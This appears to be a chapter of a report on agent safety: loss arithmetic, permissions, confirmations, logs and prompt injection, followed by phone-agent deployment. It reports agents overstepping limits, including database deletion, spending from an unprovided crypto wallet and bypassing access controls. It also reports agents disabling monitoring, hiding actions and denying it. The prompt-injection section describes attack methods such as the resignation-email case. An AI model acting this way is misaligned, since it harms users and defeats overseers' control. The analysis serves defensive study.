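The rule also gives too little weight to rare disasters. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $40,000 has an expected loss of 40 cents, less than the cost of a check. But someone who took that risk ten times a day would have about a 3.6% chance of losing the money within a year. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, each scored from 0.25 for minor to 1 for severe.

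### Targets in aviation and industry

Older industries set separate targets for dangerous failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest grade of industrial safety system.

Even the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion hours would allow some disasters in a popular product. If ten million people each ran an agent for an hour a day, such an error would happen about every 100 days.

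These targets cover only dangerous failures, so an aircraft can have many minor faults and still meet them. Similarly, an agent that often gets small things wrong could meet a strict target if it had no way to cause a serious loss.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A user can give an agent a prepaid card with $60 on it, copies of files instead of the originals, or access to a calendar but not a bank account. The bank or the operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

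Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than denying it permission. In 2025 an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. It could not have done so from an account without permission to delete the data.

In autumn 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, was using Meta's Muse to sell things on Facebook Marketplace and had set a minimum price for one item. Despite this instruction, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Meta acknowledged the error.

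Permissions can also be wider than they look. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a reporter testing Operator gave it his logins for grocery delivery services so that it could compare prices. He hadn't considered that those accounts held his saved credit cards. Agents sometimes ask for more access than they need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

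A spending cap limits only the account it applies to, and an agent may find another. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 reports of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, then reasoned that anyone could steal the "effectively abandoned" funds. It made a payment to complete its task. In another, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

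Neither case involved a customer's agent, and 19 reports can't show how often such things happen without a count of all the runs. But the two cases are a reason not to rely on a cap if the agent can also reach passwords or payment details elsewhere.

Muse and OpenAI's Dots each work on their own cloud computers, away from the files on the user's laptop. If an agent fills its disk, as one did on OSWorld 2.0, it harms only the cloud computer. This isolation doesn't protect the accounts the agent logs in to, since an email sent from a cloud computer still reaches its recipient.

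Isolation also fails when agents share a machine. In October 2026, after agents had shared one cloud computer, an agent called Grok Bot exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, according to Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*. Read-only access to a bank account prevents payments but not such leaks. Meta may have had a related problem. Its Muse agent sent users chats seemingly meant for other people, and employees worried that it was mixing up accounts, according to internal company posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

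### Asking before acting

With a confirmation, the harness pauses before making a purchase or sending a message, describes the action and waits for the user to agree. This works only if the harness does pause. OpenAI said Operator would ask before any purchase, but when the Washington Post reporter told it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, it bought some without asking, and he found out from his credit card app. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

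OpenAI admitted that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements, including better detection of ambiguous situations that need confirmation. This suggests that confirmations depended at least partly on the model detecting when they were needed. A shop or bank that requires approval for every payment doesn't rely on the model to detect this.

The confirmation also has to be accurate. Operator reported the price of the eggs as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. If it had asked first and quoted that figure, the reporter might have approved a purchase that cost almost $12 more. A preview avoids this problem if it shows the shopping cart, the finished email or the changed spreadsheet cells instead of the agent's summary. Previews don't prevent every mistake, though, because someone who reads only the text of an email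 won't notice that it's addressed to the wrong Anna.

Users can also switch confirmations off without understanding what they have given up. When Robb first connected Muse to Facebook Marketplace, he chose "always allow", but he still expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address. Muse agreed to sell his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this. The same permission covered answering a question about a keyboard and giving a stranger his address, although a mistake with the address could do far more harm.

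### Approving without reading

If an agent asks permission for everything, users may approve its requests without checking them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

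An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But even people who caught three times as many of the commands would have missed more than half. At a 13.6% catch rate, checking the no-returns order would take 50 cents' worth of time and save less than 14 cents. Checking the $2,000 transfer would still be worthwhile, but it would leave an expected loss of almost $35, so the user would do better to make the transfer by hand.

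Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users monitor the work and step in when necessary. They may also have more to correct because they no longer refuse actions beforehand.

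Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to have the user choose between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval for an action.

Anthropic has responded to careless approval by having another model do most of the checking. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

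The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

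These are a company's figures for its own product, and they may not hold for less obvious dangers. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing) reports a test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in 128 ambiguous scenarios. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, partly because the content they read can contain hidden attacks.

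Another remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to read the plans.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would contain one or two irreversible ones on average, few enough that a user could reasonably be expected to read a confirmation prompt for each. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each call in isolation and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. An agent that handles someone's email would probably take irreversible actions more often.

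### Logs

A log of each action lets someone find a mistake and perhaps repair it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal its actions. None effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only partly reassuring, because incidents that left no trace could not be listed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

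A log also helps only if someone reads it in time. The cryptocurrency payment was made on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September. OpenAI disclosed four June incidents that week in October, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. A household is unlikely to be more diligent, so alerts from outside the agent are valuable. The reporter learned of the egg purchase within minutes because his card company notified him.

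Checking each action separately may not be enough for agents that work for hours, since steps that look harmless can add up to something the user never wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose persistence led to unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model, and restored it on a limited basis only after adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

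### What can be undone

Software can reverse an action if it saved the earlier state beforehand. A word processor stores old versions, a deleted file stays in the trash, and a virtual machine can return to a saved copy of its whole disk. The agent must not be able to delete these backups. Whether a command is destructive can also depend on when it runs. Before a command that discards changes to a program's files, Claude Code's auto mode checks for unsaved work.

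Outside the user's own machine, undoing something usually means taking another action to compensate for it. The user can cancel an order before it ships or return it afterwards, though a return may take half an hour and the user may have to pay postage.

A sent email is harder to undo because a copy sits on a server the sender doesn't control. Some email programs have an "undo" button, but it works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. After that, the sender can only write again to apologise. Other information can't be recalled once it's shared, either. Robb could disconnect Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer would still know his address. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, even if the user later withdraws its access.

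For actions like these, a delay can create a chance to undo them. Let d be the chance that someone notices a mistake in time and U the cost of undoing it. The expected loss is then

p × [d × U + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose a bank holds the $2,000 transfer for a day and cancelling it costs the user $5 worth of time. If the user notices nine in ten mistakes, the expected loss falls from $40 to about $4. If the user notices only one in ten, it is still about $36. Mistakes are hard to notice when the agent reports failures as successes, so the hold works much better if the bank sends the user the payee's name and the amount.

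## Hidden instructions in web pages and messages

Strangers may deliberately cause some of an agent's worst mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and one message tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent treats that text as an instruction from its user, it sends the documents. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which discusses the risk to Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that clicks and types for the user.

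OpenAI found a working attack of this sort in its own tests. An AI model trained to attack the agent planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

### One stream of text

These attacks are possible because the harness combines the developer's rules, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the contents of the latest page or message into one sequence for the model. The harness labels each part, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the parts differently. Older software had a similar flaw when it mixed commands with data that strangers had typed in. Programmers largely fixed it by passing the data separately, so that the computer never ran it as a command. A language model has no separate channel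 for data.

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's and user's instructions outrank anything in a web page or file. Training makes a model likely to follow the ranking but can't guarantee that it will.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. A clinic's website may tell patients to enter an insurance number before choosing a time, and an agent that disregards this can't move the appointment. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request. Attackers try to mislead it, for example by disguising their text as an official rule or as the model's own earlier reasoning.

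### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Without private data, the agent has nothing to leak. If it reads only the user's own files, a stranger has no way to instruct it. If it can't send anything, the data stays where it is. Opening a web address counts as sending, because it can pass information to whoever runs the site.

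An email agent has all three, since the inbox holds both private data and text from strangers. A browser agent logged in to the user's accounts usually has them too. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and that a browser agent can do many different things once an attacker has influenced it. Some attacks do harm without leaking private data. They can get an agent to delete files or place orders, and a malicious calendar invitation can reach the devices in a smart home.

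The user may not notice a successful attack, because most people read only the agent's final message, and the attack can make the agent leave the harmful action out of it.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them current in late 2025. In each scenario, a participant wrote part of an email, file or web page and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the participant also had to get the agent to hide the action from the user.

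Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the computer-use scenarios, it averaged 3.13% across models, with 1.1% against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini.

The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

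The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn with the agent. They didn't test attacks that build up over several turns.

Developers' own tests cover newer models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises those for Claude Mythos Preview from April, and The Decoder gives those for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The tests differ, so only rows with the same test are comparable:

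| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extra safeguards | Computer use | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, a general injection test | 1 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART | 100 | 4.8% |
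| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included, but the company also warned that the newer model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

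OpenAI's lowest failure rate is for direct injections, in which the attack is in the message the user sends. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections written by the company's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red. This rate is weak evidence of how safely an agent can read a stranger's web page. On several tests of attacks in web pages and developer tools, the model resisted more than 97%, so it may have failed on nearly 3%.

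### Why 1% is not a low rate

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, seen from the attacker's side. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.05%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 100 attempts and 39% in 1,000.

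Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 would mean a 98% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200. For Mythos Preview on ART, independence would imply 45% after 100 attempts, and the measured rate was 4.8%. A model probably resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and is much weaker in others, so repeating an attack where the model is strong achieves little.

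But attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues found that an AI attacker did better when it revised one attack after each response than when it spent the same number of tries on separate attacks. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. It had advantages that criminals would usually lack, such as large amounts of computing power and training against OpenAI's own models. Even so, people's success rates in the competition may be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

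An attacker can also practise in private on a simulated copy of an agent before attacking the real one. GPT-Red did this with an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In the real attack, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

Attackers can rehearse, so a user may receive only the attack that worked, and the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to that user's risk. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. The 44 attacks in their set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Although 99.5% of the attempts against Opus 4.5 failed, someone who receives an email containing one of the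 successful attacks faces roughly an even chance that it will work again.

### Training models to resist

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack models that were learning to defend themselves. In each round, GPT-Red could change one thing the defender would read, such as a search result or a file. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender took the harmful action, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

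The defender's reward matters because a model that refuses to do anything is also hard to hijack. OpenAI reports that it checked for needless refusals and that the training left GPT-5.6's general abilities intact. If so, users lose almost nothing from this defence, though the training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of its kind.

Its weakness is that a model may learn to resist the attacks it has practised on and still fall for new ones. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reduced that to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a big drop but still a high rate for an attack it knew about. Participants in Gray Swan's competition also broke SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injections.

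### Filters and monitors

A developer can add a second model that scans incoming text for attacks or watches the agent for actions that don't fit the request. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, a technique it calls spotlighting. Defenses like these help, but Anthropic's safeguards only reduced attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

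False alarms from filters make agents less useful. If a filter wrongly blocked one page in 500, an agent that read 100 pages a day would stop needlessly once every five days on average.

Another check monitors what the agent sends out rather than what it takes in. When OpenAI's products detect that an agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outside site, they show the user exactly what it would send and ask for confirmation, or block the action, according to Blockchain News. This protects against data theft even if the model has followed the hidden instructions. But the confirmation step depends on users reading the request, and most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a dangerous command.

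### Limits on sites and actions

OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account, or to log in only to the sites the task needs. It also recommends narrow requests over broad ones like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for a stranger's text to steer the agent.

Limiting what an agent can access and decide makes it less useful. A logged-out agent can compare flight prices but can't change a booking, and a user who has to spell out every step saves less time. Limits also can't keep out an attack that arrives through a permitted site. For example, an agent restricted to the user's inbox still reads everything that strangers send there.

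Limits on what an agent can do also don't stop an attacker from misusing a permission the task requires. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email agent could well need permission to mark messages as read, so removing that permission would make the agent less useful.

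### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) instead assumes that an attack will fool a model and limits what the attack can achieve. Suppose a user writes, "Send my sister the clinic's new opening hours."

1. One model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the clinic's latest email, extracts the hours and sends them to the sister's address in the user's contacts.
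2. A second model reads the email and extracts the hours. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules. A rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an email.

If the clinic's email contains hidden instructions, the second model may return the wrong hours, and the sister may turn up when the clinic is closed. But the attacker can't add a step to the program or change who receives the message. The software enforces these limits, however persuasive the attack is. Microsoft's FIDES similarly labels data as trusted or untrusted, and private or public, and blocks actions that would break rules based on those labels.

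An agent is less flexible if it is built to keep the text it reads from determining its actions. If a user writes, "Do what my landlord's email asks," such an agent must refuse or check with the user, because the email would determine what it does. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones will block some harmless requests.

Computer-use agents are affected most, because nearly every click depends on what the last screen showed. The first model could plan for several possibilities in advance, but an attacker who controls the page could still influence which one the agent picks. Long jobs also change partway through. In OSWorld 2.0's purchasing task, a colleague's chat message changed the budget, and the agent had to act on it. A design that stops strangers' messages from changing the plan has to recognize the colleague's message as an exception.

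### Solved or only managed

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are difficult. It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier that month that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, Tech Digest reported. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) cites experts who went further, calling the risks "a feature not a bug". They have a point, since an agent is useful largely because it can act on what it reads.

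By summer 2026, The Decoder had suggested in a headline, based on Claude Opus 5's results, that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier gave his post a more cautious title, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). That July, OpenAI's researchers were optimistic about training attackers and defenders against each other but still described robustness as "far from solved."

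CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each target. Blocking every attack in a fixed set is therefore weaker evidence of security than blocking every attack from people who are free to invent new ones. More capable models also aren't necessarily safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks in the competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

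Training alone hasn't provided a guarantee against hidden instructions, and designs like CaMeL provide one only by restricting what the agent can do. The problem could still be called solved if successful attacks were rare enough to ignore, which depends on how often agents meet a good attack. An agent could make the $2,000 bank transfer unchecked only if it erred less than once in 4,000 times. If one such transfer in 100 exposed the agent to an attack aimed at the payment, then at Mythos Preview's rate of 0.43% the attacker would succeed about once in 23,000 transfers, which is well within that limit. A rehearsed attack that works half the time would succeed once in 200 transfers.

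## Agents on phones, and whether apps let them in

Phones restrict software more tightly than computers do. On a laptop, a program can usually open the user's documents and, with the user's permission, watch the screen and click in other programs. On a phone, each app runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from other apps. A food delivery app can't read the user's chats or press a button in the banking app, and neither can an agent that the user installs as an ordinary app. The operating system's maker decides which software may read and tap the screen.

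A phone also holds payment cards and helps prove who its owner is. When someone logs in to a bank on a laptop, the bank often texts a code to their phone as a second check. An agent on the laptop can't pass that check by itself, but an agent that controls the phone can read the code. A hijacked agent could therefore do more harm on a phone than on a laptop, which gives phone makers and banks a good reason to be careful.

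### Three routes into an app

An app's developer can declare actions to the operating system, such as "book a ride" with a pickup point and a destination. The phone's assistant then calls the action without using the app's screens. Apple's system for this is App Intents. Like any connector, it covers only the actions the developer chose to include.

The phone's own assistant can also control the screen, looking and acting in a repeated cycle as an agent on a computer does. This takes deep access to the system. The first phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant used an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software create taps in other apps, according to Lü's hands-on review for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* (2026). Android reserves this permission for software signed with the phone maker's private key, so an outside company must partner with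 a manufacturer. GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) explains that ordinary accessibility tools can tap too, but have to keep the app in the foreground, while Doubao's assistant can work in the background.

The third route is to run the agent in a browser or on a rented phone in a data centre, with the user's phone only passing on requests. No phone maker has to grant special access. But the agent has to log in to the user's accounts from an unfamiliar machine, which can look like a break-in, so a site may demand a code or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots). The agent also can't use cards or fingerprints stored on the user's phone.

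### AndroidWorld and harder tests

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether agents can operate phone apps. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, including a calendar, an expense tracker and a text editor. The test fills in new names, dates and phone numbers for each run, and a script checks the state of the phone afterwards. In 2024 the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks. An agent designed for desktop websites did worse, even after the researchers adapted it to Android.

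Several models have since more than doubled that score, but they do much worse on MobileWorld, a harder test from 2026. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) gives these success rates for the same models on both:

| Model | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-UI-235B | 76.7% | 39.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7% | 12.8% |

MobileWorld has 201 tasks, also in 20 apps. The main difference is that 62.2% of its tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld, according to *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026). An agent may have to find a date in one app, remember it and enter it in another. Qwen3-VL's score was four fifths lower on MobileWorld than on AndroidWorld, while GUI-Owl's was only a little over a third lower, so an AndroidWorld score is a poor guide to how an agent will handle longer tasks. None of the three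 models in the table is among the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so the table probably understates what agents can now do on a phone.

AndroidWorld is also much more predictable than a real phone. It runs on software that imitates a Pixel 6 with a fixed copy of Android 13, and it doesn't systematically vary the apps' appearance or the data already in them, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. Many of the apps are open-source programs whose developers have no commercial reason to keep an agent out.

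Newer tests use the apps people have on their phones. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. The 12 leading agents it tested still fell well short of what everyday use requires, even though the test lacks complex tasks that span several apps. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) introduces MobileWorld-Real, which runs on physical phones, where agents encounter pop-ups, expired logins, permission requests and CAPTCHAs. Its results are harder to check, because a script can reset and inspect an imitation app but not a live shopping service.

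### Gemini on Android

Google's Gemini began operating other companies' apps in March 2026, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and later on Google's Pixel 10. At first it could use only six apps: Uber, Lyft, Starbucks and three food delivery services. In July Google announced an expansion to more than 40. By November Google's software contained a hidden list of 134 apps, 114 in the stable version of Android and 20 only in a test version, according to *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026).

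Gemini can't automate an app that isn't on the list. The app must also carry the right signing certificate, a cryptographic mark of who made it, so a fake Uber app can't pass for the real one. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. As a result, one company can get business over another regardless of which app the user prefers. Gemini also can't yet directly operate Microsoft Word and Outlook, even though they are on the list.

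The Pixel 11 has had the feature since its launch. Singh (2026) reports in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that a November update extended it on the Pixel 10 from the US to India, Japan and the UK. A handful of recent Samsung flagships also support it, and Shaik (2026) covers the longer list of apps coming to Galaxy phones in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*. A supported phone with the latest software may still lack the feature, because Google switches it on from its own servers. Singh couldn't find the setting that Google's instructions describe, and had to test for the feature by asking Gemini to use an app.

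Singh asked Gemini to find a ride to the airport and say whether prices were unusually high. It opened Uber, compared the options, and reported the fares and that there was no surge pricing. It also added groceries to a basket in Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, though both tasks took some back-and-forth. Singh found screen control less frustrating than the connectors some other companies offer, but Gemini's connectors to Google's own apps worked perfectly. These errands show that the product works outside a demonstration, though one reviewer's tests are too few to show how often Gemini fails.

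The user has to give permission for each app, can watch Gemini work in a small window, and can stop it or take over. When shopping, Gemini opens the checkout page but always leaves the user to review the order and pay. Google also offers a separate, general-purpose Gemini agent, which became free in November, according to *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026).

### Siri in iOS 27

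In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would draw on the user's messages and other personal information, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. It postponed these features in March 2025. Apple released the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, to the public with iOS 27 in September 2026.

Reviewers found Siri AI a clear improvement. Viticci, in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after a month with the test version. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, was less enthusiastic and judged it practical but plain. David Pogue, a technology journalist, tried 125 requests, and Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, credits Siri with completing more than 100 of them. This is good evidence that Siri can handle a wide range of requests, but weaker evidence that it handles them reliably.

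Siri's usefulness in other companies' apps depends heavily on their developers. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that a July test version could retrieve information from those apps. Changing a booking is a much bigger step than retrieving it, and a developer may be happy to allow only retrieval. A company that earns money when people browse its app has little reason to declare an action that lets them skip the browsing.

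### The Doubao phone and its rivals

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched the consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on September 14, 2026. Two days later Nubia, a brand of the phone maker ZTE, began selling the NaviX Ultra with the assistant built in. Prices start at 5,999 yuan, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). The shopping site JD.com had taken 396,000 reservations for an expected supply of about 200,000 phones. That suggests interest extends well beyond enthusiasts, though the reservations may not all become sales.

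Doubao's screen control is still in beta. When Lü asked for a hot latte, the assistant couldn't use Taobao's delivery service or JD.com, so it suggested Douyin, ByteDance's own video and shopping app. It chose a Luckin Coffee shop there and left the payment to Lü. It refused to book train or plane tickets because that involves identity documents and payment passwords. It also refused to answer a WeChat message, warning that the account might be banned.

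Ordering a car worked better because the ride company Caocao had agreed to take part. Once the user has logged in and turned on password-free payment, Doubao can plan the trip, choose a type of car and place the order. This comes closer to unsupervised use than anything in Singh's test, and it depends on an agreement between two companies as well as on the model.

Other Chinese manufacturers have similar products. Honor released MagicOS 11 on September 15 with an assistant that can carry out tasks of more than 100 steps, though that figure doesn't show how often it finishes them. Huawei has built its Xiaoyi assistant more deeply into HarmonyOS 7. The AI company StepFun has been more cooperative, making agreements that cover Meituan, Alipay and the ride service DiDi, but in September it was not yet mass-producing its phone. One telecoms analyst told the Global Times that Doubao enhanced existing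 phones but was not enough to reshape the industry (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*).

### Why a capable agent can still be shut out

Doubao's caution about WeChat dates from December 2025, when Nubia sold a limited number of M153 prototypes for 3,499 yuan each. They sold out immediately, and some resellers asked as much as 36,000 yuan. The assistant could move between WeChat, Taobao and the delivery app Meituan, reading the screen and tapping for the user. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out and that Taobao and banking apps required extra verification.

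Lü describes this as the big apps blacklisting the assistant. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* reports that a WeChat representative denied any specific action and suggested that existing security controls might have reacted. Both accounts are plausible, since software that taps through an app looks much like the bots those controls are meant to stop. Doubao then disabled automation in financial apps, competitive games and schemes that reward users for activity.

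For the second phone, ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers refuse all automation or only automation of certain pages and actions, such as posting, deleting or claiming rewards. For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. Since October 14, ByteDance has been gradually giving it access to apps whose developers haven't replied, depending on how risky each app is. Gemini, by contrast, can't operate an app until Google adds it to its list.

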